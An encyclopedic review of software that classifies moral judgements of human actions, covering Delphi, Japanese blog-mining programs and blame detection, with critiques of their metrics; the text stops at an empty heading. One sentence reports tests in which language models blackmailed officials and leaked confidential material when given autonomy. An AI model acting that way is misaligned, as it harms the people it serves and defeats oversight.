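# Automatic classification of moral judgements about human actions from web text

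## What the software is asked to decide

Automatic classification of moral judgements is a task in natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with human language. A program receives an action phrase, which is a short description of something a person did, and labels it as, for example, praiseworthy, acceptable or blameworthy. It bases the label on text that people have written, much of it on the web. Researchers began to design such programs in the mid-2000s with household robots in mind. They have since used blogs, the rulings of online forums and ratings by crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay. Many now ask a language model directly, which is a neural network trained to predict text.

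An action phrase such as "breaking a promise" can be classified by whether the experience is pleasant or unpleasant (and for whom), whether the rules people live by permit it, or whether the person who did it deserves blame. The phrase leaves out most of what matters for blame, since someone who missed a dinner because they stopped at a road accident also broke a promise. If a program returns "negative" for this phrase, that label covers pleasantness, but it is much less clear whether it covers permission or blame.

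### Positive is not the same as praiseworthy

To be praiseworthy, an action has to deserve credit, and sentiment analysis does not test for this. It automatically detects polarity, which is whether a word or sentence is positive or negative in tone. It is still the obvious place to start, because its tools are plentiful and accept almost any sentence. *Praiseworthy Act Recognition Using Web-based Knowledge and Semantic Categories*, by Rzepka, Matsumoto and Araki (2016), gives the example "I saw a movie", which sentiment tools label as positive although it gives a listener no reason to compliment the speaker. An action can also be praiseworthy without being cheerful. Many people would think well of regretting one's sins, but the program that Rzepka and colleagues built mislabelled that phrase when it relied on a general lexicon, a list of words sorted into categories such as positive ("happy")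 and negative ("lose").

The word "bad" causes similar trouble. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) presented Delphi, a language model trained on crowdworkers' judgements of everyday situations. Given "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy", Delphi returned "it's bad". In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected that drinking the milk may be unhealthy or uncomfortable but is not unethical. They found the same ambiguity in "should". The answer to "should I do my homework?" can depend on whether the person asking means their desires, their goals or the rules, and the question is ethical only if they mean the rules.

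Delphi's developers deliberately included a wide range of cases. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the system, cites arguments from moral psychology that there is no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. This is a fair reason to include "speaking loudly in a library", but not the soy milk example, which involves neither a moral norm nor a convention.

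### Norms, events and agents

The psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) distinguish three kinds of moral judgement in *A Theory of Blame*. People state or affirm norms ("you must keep your promises"), evaluate events against those norms ("it was bad that the promise was broken"), and evaluate agents for their part in those events ("she deserves blame for breaking it").

Blaming a person requires more justification than evaluating an event. Nobody accepts "he deserves blame, but I can't tell you why", although, as Malle and colleagues point out, a speaker can call something wrong without being able to explain why. To blame someone, the speaker has to cite facts about the person, such as whether he caused the outcome, whether he meant to, what his reasons were and whether he could have prevented it.

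Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, later refined the scheme into four classes by treating "morally wrong" separately from "bad". For example, breaking one's own leg is bad, while breaking someone else's leg on purpose is wrong. He also reviews evidence that people treat "wrong" and "not permissible" differently. In one experiment on the trolley dilemma, in which diverting a runaway train kills one person and saves several, 65% of participants called the diversion permissible. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% of a second group should have called it wrong, but 49% did.

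The evidence is mixed, however. Malle also reports studies in which people rated the same violations almost identically whether the question used "wrong", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". He suspects this is because the studies asked about actions already performed and used a rating scale for every question, which may have made the answers more similar. Nearly all of this research concerns condemnation, so there is less psychological research to inform software for recognising praise.

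### What each set of labels captures

The designer's choice of labels determines which of these judgements ends up in the data. Rzepka and colleagues used two classes, praiseworthy and not praiseworthy. Three judges labelled 119 action phrases, with the option of answering "hard to tell", and settled on an answer for only 54. The "not praiseworthy" class covers both going to the cinema and hating somebody, which a robot ought to respond to differently. The question is worded as a judgement of agents, but the inputs were little more than a noun and a verb, such as "to congratulate a friend", with no particular person and no motive. A judge has to imagine a typical case to label such a phrase, so the result is probably closer to an evaluation of an event than to praise for anyone.

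A third class can hold neutral cases. Also in 2016, Orizu and He, in *Detecting Expressions of Blame or Praise in Text*, sorted people's accounts of their own emotional experiences into blame, praise and others, then recorded whether the blame or praise was directed at the writer or at someone else. This is much closer to evaluating agents, since a writer forced to leave a job belongs under "others" because coercion removes the blame. However, the label records the blame that a sentence expresses, which a reader might not share.

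Rating scales suit the evaluation of events. *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self* (Rzepka and Araki, 2014) describes a program whose output runs from −5 (very immoral) to +5 (very moral). Badness comes in degrees. In a billion-word collection of American English, Malle found "bad" 216 times more often in graded phrases, such as "how bad", than in all-or-nothing ones. Words like "permissible" showed no such pattern, which suggests that a scale fits norms poorly.

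The Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole provides another format. Users describe a personal conflict, and the community decides whether the writer, the other party, both or neither was at fault. These verdicts evaluate the people involved in relation to one another, since one person's share of the fault depends on how the others behaved.

Free-text answers can mix judgements of events, norms and agents. When Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi variations on driving a friend to the airport, it answered "it's bad" if the car was stolen (an event), "you shouldn't" if the driver had no licence (a norm) and "it's irresponsible" if the driver was drunk, which comes close to criticising the agent. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one of the papers tested models by asking for verdicts, but the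 formats included right-or-wrong choices, rating scales, multiple choice and free text, so two systems with the same score may have answered different questions.

### From web searches to instructed models

This line of work began with Rzepka and Araki's *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?* (2005), which proposed that a household robot should search the Japanese web for people's opinions of things and the usual consequences of actions. A score comparing counts of words like "liked" and "loved" with counts of "disliked" and "hated" would show, for example, that people enjoy beer but not warm beer. Over the next decade, the same group at Hokkaido University moved from web searches to mining blogs, and by 2016 their program used a collection of 5.5 billion words.

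By 2019 researchers were also looking for moral associations in embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or sentence, chosen so that similar meanings get similar numbers. In a simplified version with two numbers, "helping a friend" might be (0.9, 0.1), "lending a hand" (0.8, 0.2) and "robbing a bank" (0.1, 0.9). A program can measure how close an action's embedding is to those of approving or disapproving words. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019) reports that a newer method of embedding sentences reflected people's moral choices more accurately than an older one.

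Delphi followed in 2021. A language model trained on enough text tends to continue "helping a friend is" with "good", and Delphi's developers trained such a model further on 1.7 million judgements from crowdworkers. Developers now often skip that step and instruct a general-purpose model to give a label. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4, a model from 2023, agreed with the crowdworkers on 79.5% of Delphi's own test data, compared with 92.8% for Delphi, but models have improved a great deal since. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that language models can reproduce people's aggregate responses to classic dilemmas, though their answers tend to be more rigid than people's and shift with the wording of the instructions.

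### How researchers score the answers

Whatever the labels, researchers usually test a program by comparing its output with the labels of annotators, the people who label examples for training or testing. Accuracy, the share of outputs that match, means little without a baseline. After Orizu and He dropped the comments on which their two annotators disagreed, 3,483 of the remaining 5,980 expressed blame, so a program that always returned "blame" would have been 58% accurate.

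Coverage is the share of inputs for which a system returns any answer, and accuracy does not measure it. In the praise experiment by Rzepka and colleagues, a small lexicon of ethical words found a match for 17 of 54 action phrases, a coverage of 31%, and gave the right label for 10 of those 17.

Precision and recall measure performance on one label at a time. For the label "praise", precision is the share of the program's "praise" outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of the real praise that it finds. The F-score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. Orizu and He compared their rule-based method with a standard classifier that learns from labelled examples. On praise, the classifier had a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.44, while the rules had 0.43 and 0.63. The F-scores are almost the same, 0.51 and 0.52, but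 a robot that gives compliments would behave very differently depending on which method it used. Given 100 comments that really express praise, the classifier would find 44 and wrongly label about 29 other comments as praise. The rules would find 63 but wrongly label about 84.

Annotators also disagree with each other, and some of their agreement is due to chance. Kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance alone would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two annotators in Orizu and He's study labelled 7,660 comments as follows.

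| | Annotator 1: blame | Annotator 1: praise | Annotator 1: others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 2: blame | 3,483 | 222 | 279 |
| Annotator 2: praise | 227 | 778 | 305 |
| Annotator 2: others | 348 | 299 | 1,719 |

The two annotators agreed on 5,980 comments, or 78.1%. Each used "blame" for a little over half of the comments, and two people who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree 39.7% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.781 − 0.397) / (1 − 0.397), or about 0.64 from these counts; Orizu and He report 0.62 and call it substantial agreement. But on 449 comments, one annotator chose "blame" and the other chose "praise".

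### Describing a judgement and making one

All of these scores measure agreement with people. Whether they also measure moral correctness depends on how one reads the label. "Blameworthy" can be read descriptively, as a description of what some group of people judge, or normatively, as a claim about what is in fact blameworthy. A label can be correct on the first reading and incorrect on the second. For example, a program that labelled child labour "acceptable" might describe the opinions of a nineteenth-century mill town quite accurately.

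Delphi's developers, Jiang and colleagues, chose the descriptive reading. They describe a system that predicts the judgements of US participants, and they released the training data without necessarily endorsing the judgements in it. Talat and colleagues reply that a system which returns a moral judgement for any input is normative whatever its makers intend, because calling an action wrong means saying that people ought not to do it. They add that a set of norms is useless if it contradicts itself, even though conflicting opinions are normal in a description of a population.

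This objection seems right about a program that prints "it's wrong" without indicating whose opinion that is. It has less force against a program that reports what share of a named group would condemn the action, since anyone can check that by asking the group. Research often doesn't make this distinction clear. Snoswell and colleagues found that 52 of their 69 papers score models against a reference answer treated as "ground truth". They argue that reasonable people can often disagree about moral questions, so there is no single correct answer to match.

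How the label is interpreted matters most when someone uses it. Description is enough for social research, and Rzepka and Araki suggest that a program of this kind could help social scientists compare cultures. But Rzepka and colleagues also wanted a companion robot that could praise children, elderly people or depressed users at the right moment, and a robot that acts on the label applies somebody's standard. The same is true of content moderation, where a label may determine whether a post stays up, and of chatbots that give moral advice.

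Developers also use moral classifiers to check other AI systems. Jiang and colleagues adapted Delphi to detect hate speech and to guide a story generator, and they describe follow-up studies that used it to make dialogue systems safer and to steer software agents in text-based games. The classifier's mistakes then pass into the system it is meant to correct. A model that labels actions well may still act badly. Van Duijn and colleagues describe tests in which models that did well on ordinary safety and judgement evaluations blackmailed officials or leaked confidential material once they had autonomy and conflicting goals.

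## Searching blogs for the consequences of an action

People who write about their lives tend to say what they did and then what happened as a result. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki at Hokkaido University built programs that use this habit. If bloggers who mention stealing go on to mention police and tears, a program can infer that stealing is bad without being given a rule against theft. In their 2005 proposal, they wrote that most people behave ethically without studying ethics, just as people learn to speak without studying grammar.

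The program counts what happened after an action, so it mainly evaluates events, as Malle and colleagues use the term. An early plan by Rzepka, Masui and Araki (2009), in *The First Challenge to Discover Morality Level In Text Utterances*, also included counting expressions that state norms, such as "not allowed" and "should". The versions the group later tested rely on words for feelings and for social reactions, such as praise or arrest.

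### From an action phrase to a label

The 2016 program by Rzepka and colleagues, designed to recognise praiseworthy actions, takes as input a Japanese phrase made up of a noun, a particle and a verb. In *yakusoku-o yaburu* ("to break a promise"), *yakusoku* means "promise", *yaburu* means "break", and the particle *o* marks *yakusoku* as the object. A standard language tool separates the three parts.

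The program then turns the phrase into search queries. It gives the verb 15 endings that express a condition or an order in time, as in "after breaking a promise", "when breaking a promise" or "broke a promise and then". A sentence that contains one of these is likely to go on to describe a result. Japanese bloggers often leave out the particle, so the program makes another 15 queries without it, and also searches for the verb's dictionary form.

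The program runs these queries on a collection of posts from Ameba, a Japanese blog service. In *Automatically Annotating A Five-Billion-Word Corpus of Japanese Blogs*, Ptaszynski, Rzepka and colleagues (2012) put its size at 5.6 billion words in 354 million sentences from 60,658 bloggers, though other papers from the group give 5.5 billion words. The program then replaces emoticons with full stops, because bloggers often end sentences with them, and discards very short or very long sentences. It also reduces verbs to their dictionary forms and groups words into meaningful chunks, so that "was beating his brother" becomes "beat brother", which is easier to match with a word list.

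The search counts only words to the right of the action. If a blogger writes that a man was unhappy for years, then married and his life improved, "unhappy" should not count against marriage. Rzepka and colleagues tested this choice with one of their word lists on actions that their judges had written. Matching to the right of the action gave 63.5% correct labels, compared with 53.7% for matching to the left and 58.2% for using the whole sentence.

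Each match counts as one, however strong the word, whereas the 2005 proposal gave "loved" and "hated" 1.3 times the weight of "liked" and "disliked". The program labels the action praiseworthy if more than half of the matches are positive, and not praiseworthy if more than half are negative. If no listed word follows the action anywhere, the program gives no answer.

As an example with invented counts, suppose the program searches for "breaking a promise" and has 450 sentences left after cleaning. In 410 of them, no listed word follows the action, so they do not affect the result. The other 40 contain one listed word each, of which 25 are negative, such as "cried" and "scolded", and 15 are positive, such as "relieved" and "forgave". The positive share is 15/40, or 37.5%, so the label is "not praiseworthy".

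A different threshold could change this result. The group's earlier programs had a third label, "ambiguous", for positive shares near the middle. If "ambiguous" runs from 40% to 60%, breaking a promise is labelled bad, but if it runs from one third to two thirds, the same 40 sentences make it ambiguous. The program also counts "I broke my promise, but she forgave me" as evidence in favour of breaking promises, although forgiveness implies that the speaker did something wrong.

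A threshold of 50% is also a problem because Japanese bloggers write about good feelings more often than bad ones. When Ptaszynski and colleagues labelled the whole collection automatically, they found 22.4 million sentences with only positive emotions and 12.8 million with only negative ones, a positive share of 64%. The moral program might therefore classify an action as praiseworthy even if it made no difference to anybody's mood. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the labelling tool also used emoticons and interjections, which the moral program ignores. The experiments used fixed thresholds, although it would have been easy to compare each action with the average for the collection.

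### Words for feelings and words for punishment

Most of the moral content comes from the word lists. The oldest is based on the work of Akira Nakamura, who spent decades collecting emotional expressions from Japanese literature and sorted them into ten classes: joy, fondness, relief, anger, sadness, fear, shame, dislike, excitement and surprise. His dictionary includes proverbs and idioms as well as single words. For the 2016 experiment, Rzepka and colleagues dropped excitement and surprise, which can be pleasant or unpleasant, and kept 526 positive and 756 negative entries as the "Literature Lexicon".

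Feelings alone do not show whether anyone approved of an action, so the group added a list of social consequences. They based it on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages. In his account, children first try to avoid punishment and then look for personal benefit. Later, people care about the approval of others and then about law and order, and some go on to reason from a social contract or universal principles. In *Polarization of Consequence Expressions for an Automatic Ethical Judgment*, Rzepka and Araki (2012) turned the earlier stages into five pairs of categories, which they filled mainly from thesauri.

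| Positive category | Entries | Negative category | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 18 | Reprimands | 33 |
| Awards | 25 | Penalties | 15 |
| Society's approval | 8 | Society's disapproval | 8 |
| Legal | 8 | Illegal | 8 |
| Forgivable | 6 | Unforgivable | 5 |

This list is closer to praise and blame than a list of emotions is, but it borrows little from Kohlberg beyond the headings. He was interested in the reasons people give for their judgements, while the program counts the rewards and punishments that followed an action. Komuda, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2010) acknowledge the danger in *Machine Moral Development*. A child who is grounded for a day for killing a hamster and for a week for eating sweets before dinner will conclude that eating the sweets was worse. A program that learns from the punishments bloggers mention could make the same mistake.

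The third and much larger list comes from *Extracting Semantic Orientations of Words using Spin Model* (Takamura, Inui and Okumura, 2005). It was built with a model from physics that treats each word in a network like an electron, with a spin that points up (positive) or down (negative). The list scores 55,102 words from −1 to 1, but almost 50,000 of them are negative, and the scores near zero are unreliable. For example, the Japanese word for "mom" has a negative score. Rzepka and colleagues kept the 3,000 most positive and 3,000 most negative words and called them the Statistical Lexicon.

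### Bentham's arithmetic

Counting words gives a moment's annoyance the same weight as a year of grief. To correct this, the group planned to use the felicific calculus, a method for adding up pleasure and pain that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham published in 1789. It measures a pleasure or pain by its intensity, its duration, its certainty and how soon it will come. The other factors are how likely it is to lead to more of the same kind (fecundity), how likely it is not to lead to the opposite kind (purity), and how many people it affects (extent).

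Rzepka and Araki (2013), in *Possible Usage of Sentiment Analysis for Calculating Vectors of Felific Calculus*, explain how a program might estimate each of these from text. For intensity, the program adds 0.5 to the score of a match that follows a word such as "very" and subtracts 0.5 after a word such as "a bit". For certainty, words like "certainly" and "maybe" change the score by the same amount. For duration, it converts expressions of time into days, so rain "from morning till evening" lasts 0.4582 days, or 11 hours. Fecundity and purity would be estimated by further searches for what usually follows a given state. Extent would be estimated by counting the people mentioned, which is difficult when they are described only as "a crowd". Rzepka and Araki also prepared words for "soon" and "later" but could not agree on how these should affect the score.

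The same paper describes a program that searches for motives by matching words to the left of the action with 14 instincts from the psychologist William McDougall, such as escape, curiosity and mating. The program found an instinct for only about half of the phrases. The top instinct was correct for 75% of those, but Rzepka was the only judge. The program attributed cheating on a partner to the parental instinct and travelling by plane to repulsion. The scores in the 2015 and 2016 experiments came from plain counting and used neither the motives nor the full calculus.

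### Early results, and how few sentences lay behind them

Before the group had its own blog collection, Komuda and colleagues searched Yahoo Japan for phrases like "because of stealing money" and collected up to 500 search-result extracts for each form. For "stealing money" they found nine emotion words, mostly for anger and sadness, and the social words indicated punishment. But the program associated "deceiving somebody" with joy (12 of 37 matches) and forgiveness, and eating beef with punishment. One of the five emotion words for "killing 3 people" expressed joy, which they thought might come from a video game review.

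These programs had trouble with phrases about something being done to a person. "Being deceived" produced reprimands, although the victim has done nothing wrong. The emotion words around an action can describe the person who did it, the person it happened to or somebody who watched, and the programs added them all together.

Ptaszynski and colleagues report that the web-based program was correct for 86% of more than 100 test phrases. In 2012, Rzepka and Araki, from the same group, compared a Yahoo version with outside raters. Seven Japanese people aged 22 to 29 rated 72 actions from −5 (most unethical) to +5 (most ethical), and the program matched only 55.1% of their judgements. The two tests used different phrases, which may explain part of the gap. But Rzepka and Araki also acknowledged that no third party had evaluated their earlier use of the social word list.

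Komuda, Rzepka and Araki wanted to stop using Yahoo, which was slow and limited the number of searches. The blog collection was faster but had far less text. In *Aristotelian Approach and Shallow Search Settings for Fast Ethical Judgment* (2013), they found that no conditional form of "stealing something" occurred in the blogs more than four times, whereas one form of "drinking alcohol" occurred 406 times. With the original method, the program found consequences for only six actions. They therefore shortened the verbs to their stems and dropped the conditional endings, which roughly doubled the number of answers compared with full verbs. However, the matching sentences no longer had to describe a consequence.

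Stemming the verbs did not reduce accuracy. The 2012 program was correct on 77% of the actions it could judge when it used emotion words and 70.3% when it used social ones. This accuracy depended on cutting Nakamura's dictionary from 1,677 expressions to the 145 most frequent, because many of the older literary expressions produced false matches. With the full dictionary, accuracy was 40.7%, so the makers' choice of words strongly affected the results even though they wrote no moral rules.

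Rzepka described the result as a surprise in a blog post, *Ethics without semantics* (2012). He had written the simple version for a live demonstration on Japanese national television and had never checked it, because it did not analyse who did what to whom. Accounts of this check differ: the 2012 paper has 72 actions and seven raters, the 2013 paper has 69 and nine, and the 2015 paper has 68 and seven. The differences are small, but with so few actions, even one or two can change a percentage.

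### The 2015 experiment

Rzepka and Araki (2015), in *Toward Artificial Ethical Learners*, went back to conditional forms and tried to make the program's analysis more careful. The program now searched for 15 forms of each verb, with up to 100 extracts for each. It skipped a sentence if a negation appeared in the same chunk as the listed word, and it counted identical sentences from one blog entry only once. They also removed troublesome characters from the word lists and added new consequences, such as "being killed". A judgement took 4.38 seconds on average.

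The researchers compared this program with the 2012 one on the 68 actions that the seven students had rated. Actions with an average rating above +2.5 counted as good, and those below −2.5 as bad. The rest counted as ambiguous, as did any action that the students marked as dependent on context. The students gave clearly opposite answers for only two actions, taking revenge and going to a love hotel, but they understood the task differently. For "driving a car", some thought of getting to work and others of accidents. One careful approach was to call eating pork ambiguous because some people object to it.

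Rzepka and Araki gave the program one point when its label matched the students', half a point when only one side said "ambiguous", and none when one said "good" and the other "bad". They called these opposite verdicts "explicit errors" and considered them the most serious kind, which seems right for a program meant to advise a robot.

The new program made two explicit errors where the old one had made six, while its F-score fell slightly, from 0.467 to 0.445. The authors regard this as a good trade, but the evidence is weak. All six old errors disappeared and two new ones appeared, so the comparison depends on eight actions. If both programs were equally prone to explicit errors, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time. The drop in F-score is also too small to mean much with 68 actions.

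The two new errors are more informative than the scores. One was "preventing conception". Most of the bloggers who described its consequences were writing about their pets, and the program could not distinguish pets from people. The other was "preventing a war", which the program judged negatively. It had found only a few examples, and in one of them a blogger wrote that telling children "war is a misery" and "war is a tragedy" is not enough to prevent wars. "Misery" and "tragedy" gave the program two negative matches, which decided the result, even though both words describe war rather than its prevention. One of the Japanese conditional forms can also express a purpose, so the search had found a sentence about how to prevent wars instead of one about the consequences of preventing them.

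Ptaszynski and colleagues report that the earlier program correctly handled a very similar phrase, "to stop a war", with joy as the most common emotion (about six of 13 matches). When a label depends on so few sentences, a small change in wording or in the search method can reverse it. The 2015 program could not judge "killing a president" because it found no sentence with a listed word.

Rzepka and Araki also expanded the test to 127 and then 207 actions. Two 23-year-old students of information science wrote the additions and rated each other's, so most actions in the larger set have a rating from only one person. The students had seen the existing actions and tended to combine them, which led to inputs such as "eating a car". Rzepka and Araki used these sets to choose settings. They tried five ranges for "ambiguous" and got the best precision with 40% to 60%, although they say the differences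 were not large. A wider range produced fewer explicit errors, as one would expect, because a program that labels more actions "ambiguous" is less likely to give the opposite of people's judgement.

### The 2016 experiment on praise

A year later, Rzepka and colleagues dropped the ambiguous label and asked only whether an action deserves praise. For the first of two sets of actions, they took 200 common verbs from the Statistical Lexicon, paired them with nouns that often accompany them, and kept the pairs that appeared at least ten times in the blogs. This produced 119 actions. After three judges (a woman in her fifties, a male university student and a schoolgirl) had labelled them, 54 remained, of which 31 were labelled worthy of praise and 23 not.

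For the second set, the same judges wrote 64 actions of their own. Half were praiseworthy, such as "passing an exam" and "helping someone", and half were not, such as "not keeping promises" and "acting selfishly". These are clear cases, because people asked for an action that doesn't deserve praise naturally think of a bad one. The set therefore hardly tests whether the program can distinguish a praiseworthy action from a merely pleasant one, such as seeing a movie, and ordinary positive and negative words should be enough to do well on it.

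The experiments used the three word lists, with the social-consequence list called the "Ethical Lexicon", and a Combined Lexicon that joins the Ethical and Literature lists. The tests were then repeated with "semantic categories" from a Japanese thesaurus, which sorts 32,600 words by meaning under headings such as "Helping / Rescuing" and "Profit / Loss". Counts from blog sentences about actions that people had labelled showed which categories were more common around praiseworthy actions and which around the others. A word from one of these categories could then add a point to either side, even if it was not in any of the lexicons.

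The table shows how many labels were correct and how many actions the program had an answer for. The last column shows the number of correct labels divided by all 64 handwritten actions, including those without an answer.

| Word list | Generated actions (54): correct / answered | Handwritten actions (64): correct / answered | Correct share of all 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 45 / 54 (83.3%) | 33 / 52 (63.5%) | 52% |
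| Literature | 28 / 42 (66.7%) | 38 / 45 (84.4%) | 59% |
| Ethical | 10 / 17 (58.8%) | 33 / 39 (84.6%) | 52% |
| Combined | 31 / 45 (68.9%) | 40 / 44 (90.9%) | 63% |
| Semantic categories only | 41 / 52 (78.8%) | 46 / 50 (92.0%) | 72% |
| Statistical + categories | 46 / 54 (85.2%) | 46 / 52 (88.5%) | 72% |
| Literature + categories | 44 / 54 (81.5%) | 47 / 50 (94.0%) | 73% |
| Ethical + categories | 40 / 52 (76.9%) | 45 / 50 (90.0%) | 70% |
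| Combined + categories | 46 / 54 (85.2%) | 47 / 50 (94.0%) | 73% |

The Statistical Lexicon did best among the four lists on the generated actions and worst on the handwritten ones. This was expected, since the verbs and nouns in the generated set came from that list. On the handwritten actions, its accuracy rose from 72.9% with 500 words to 80.8% with 1,500, then declined as less reliable words were added, so it never reached the 84.4% of the Literature Lexicon. A short list compiled by hand can evidently be better than a long automatic one.

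The hand-compiled lists were not much use on the generated actions. The Combined Lexicon labelled 31 of the 54 correctly, but a program that always answered "praiseworthy" would have done as well, since 31 of the 54 were praiseworthy. The semantic categories raised the figure to 46.

### What the 94% measures

The abstract of the 2016 paper reports "94% of agreement with human subjects". This is the best result in the table, with 47 correct labels out of 50. The program had no answer for the other 14 handwritten actions. If these count as failures, it was right about 47 of 64, or 73%. The 94% figure is appropriate for a robot that can stay silent when it has no answer, and the 73% figure for one that has to respond to everything it hears.

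Fifty actions is also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for 47 out of 50 runs from about 84% to 98%, and for 47 out of 64 it runs from about 62% to 83%. The Combined Lexicon reached 90.9% without the categories, so the improvement in accuracy to 94% is well within the margin of error. The categories contributed more by increasing the number of answers from 44 to 50. The intervals assume that the actions are a random sample of what people do, but three people made them up.

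A more serious problem is that the researchers appear to have tuned the program on the same actions that they used to test it. They derived the category weights from blog sentences about actions that the judges had labelled, then tried several combinations of weights and kept the most accurate one. The paper mentions no separate actions for the final test. If bloggers who pass an exam often mention school, for example, the program would learn to associate words about school with praise, and would then be marked correct for classifying passing an exam as praiseworthy. "School / Military" is in fact one of the categories that were much more common around praiseworthy actions.

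The paper does not make clear whether the weights came from the generated actions, the handwritten ones or both. If they came only from the generated actions, the 94% is less suspect, since the handwritten actions were meant to be different. Even so, the authors chose between combinations of weights by comparing their accuracy, and chose the 50% threshold because it gave better results than the previous year's 40% and 60%. Both choices tend to make the reported score higher than it would be on new actions, but the size of the difference can't be known without testing some.

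The categories themselves give reason for doubt. Some are plausible, such as "Helping / Rescuing" for praiseworthy actions and "Distress / Sorrow" for the others. But "Respecting / Thanking / Trusting" was more than four times as common around actions that did not deserve praise, and the final group of categories counted against an action includes "Birds". There is no obvious reason for a mention of birds to count against an action, so its inclusion looks like an accident of the particular sentences that the search returned. Such an accident would improve results on the original actions but not on new ones.

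One way to check this is to leave out one action at a time, compute the weights from the rest and then label the action left out. Until somebody does that, the safest figures are those for the plain lexicons, which contain no weights learned from labelled actions. The best of these lexicons labelled 40 of 64 handwritten actions correctly, or 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

### The case for relying on the crowd

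Rzepka and Araki were more interested in finding an alternative to writing moral rules than in the exact scores. A programmer who writes rules has to foresee every situation, and the rules reflect the views of one person or a small group. In 2005 they asked whether it would not be safer to have machines "imitating millions not few". A search for consequences can also handle phrases that nobody anticipated. In their 2014 example, a program that looks only for dangerous words would flag "killing time" because of the verb, but one that searches for what happens to people who kill time would not.

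Rzepka and colleagues also argue that their program's verdicts can be explained, because it can show the sentences it found or the proportion of positive and negative matches, while most machine learning methods are "black boxes". The 2015 errors support this. The researchers could see that the sentences behind the verdict on contraception were about pets, and they could trace the verdict on preventing war to two words in one sentence. A neural network that returned the same wrong label would not have given them such a direct way to find the cause.

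The sentences explain how the program reached its label, though, which may have little to do with why an action is right or wrong. Someone who asks why breaking a promise is wrong does not expect a count of 25 bloggers who were upset and 15 who were not. The program also depends on its few designers more than the phrase "millions not few" suggests. They wrote no rule about theft, but they decided that legality counts in an action's favour, that 145 of Nakamura's expressions were enough and that every match should have the same weight. These decisions are easier to inspect than the inside of a neural network.

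In 2014 the researchers also questioned whether most people are correct, and acknowledged that bloggers' average opinions may not represent Japanese society. They hoped to compare the results with scientific papers, laws and blogs in other languages. But they thought the crowd's experience would be enough for household robots, phones and cars, because they believed most people judge others correctly even when they explain their judgements badly. None of the experiments tested this belief, since all of them used people's opinions as the standard.

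Rzepka and colleagues suggested in 2016 that their method could label data automatically for machine learning. Rzepka and Araki later worked with Masashi Takeshita on a labelled dataset, JCommonsenseMorality. *Extended Japanese Commonsense Morality Dataset with Masked Token and Label Enhancement* (2024) describes it as 19,963 Japanese sentences, each labelled "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Many of them come in pairs that differ by a word or two, such as giving a baby medicine and giving a baby alcohol. A blog search would work poorly on such a pair, because few people write about what happened after they gave a baby alcohol.

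## Detecting who is responsible: cause, foresight and coercion

The blog programs could not distinguish the person who did something from the person it happened to, so one of them found reprimands for "being deceived". To assign blame, a program has to identify who caused an event and get enough information about that person to decide whether they deserve blame. An action phrase contains very little of this information, so the systems described here read whole sentences or stories.

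### The path from a bad event to blame

In their Path Model of Blame, Malle and colleagues set out what people need to know before they blame someone. Suppose Alex promised to collect a friend from the airport, but the friend waited there for three hours. An observer notices that this violates a norm and asks whether a person caused it. If a landslide had closed the only road, the friend might be angry but would have nobody to blame.

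If Alex did cause the wait, the observer considers whether he meant to. If he chose not to go, his reasons matter. Staying with an injured stranger would justify the choice and leave little blame, but wanting to finish a film would not. If he forgot, he had no reasons to examine, so the observer asks whether he should have prevented the wait (obligation) and whether he could have (capacity). Alex's promise gave him an obligation that a neighbour who also owned a car did not have. Capacity includes being able to foresee the wait as well as being physically able to prevent it.

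Malle and colleagues tested this order by giving people very short descriptions of bad events and letting them ask for more information. People who knew only that something bad had happened mostly asked about the cause. Once they knew that a person had caused it, they mostly asked about intention, and once they knew it was intentional, about reasons. The pattern also appeared when participants had two seconds to accept or refuse each piece of information. However, Malle and colleagues were testing their own model, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about obligation, because most studies use stories in which the obligation is obvious.

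Writers rarely state all of this explicitly, since a single word can convey several facts. In "he forgot his wife's birthday", an example from the same paper, "forgot" rules out intention and "wife" implies an obligation. A program could in principle use the same clues.

### Turning the model into rules about verbs

Orizu and He tried to do this with a parser, which identifies the grammatical relations in a sentence, and with published lists that group verbs by meaning. In doing so, they changed the Path Model considerably.

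| Path Model | Orizu and He's version | What the program looks for |
|---|---|---|
| An event violates a norm | The event is positive or negative | A verb and its object, with polarity decided by a majority vote of three lexicons |
| A person caused it | The same | A person, organisation, country or pronoun as the subject |
| Intention and capacity | Foreseeability | Verbs of communication, creation, consumption, competition, possession or motion |
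| Obligation | Coercion | Verbs of urging, forcing or forbidding |
| Reasons | Left out | Nothing |

For "I passed the exam", the parser finds the verb "passed" and its object "exam". "Passed" is a positive word, so the event is positive. The subject, "I", is a person, and because it is in the first person, any praise goes to the writer. Orizu and He do not work through the remaining steps for this sentence. The foreseeability verbs come from WordNet, a dictionary database with separate entries for passing an exam and passing a building, so the next step depends on which meaning the program picks. If the program finds foreseeability, the label is "self-praise", because the sentence has no verb of coercion.

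In "I was forced to quit the job", the program recognises "forced" as a verb of coercion, so the writer did not leave willingly and is not to blame. Nobody else can be blamed either, because the sentence does not identify who applied the pressure, so the label is "others". The rules would probably miss the same excuse in "I had no choice but to quit", which contains no verb of coercion.

A third example, "I did not speak the truth", shows how the program handles foresight. "Speak" is a verb of communication, and the program treats communication as something people do knowingly.

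### How the rules performed

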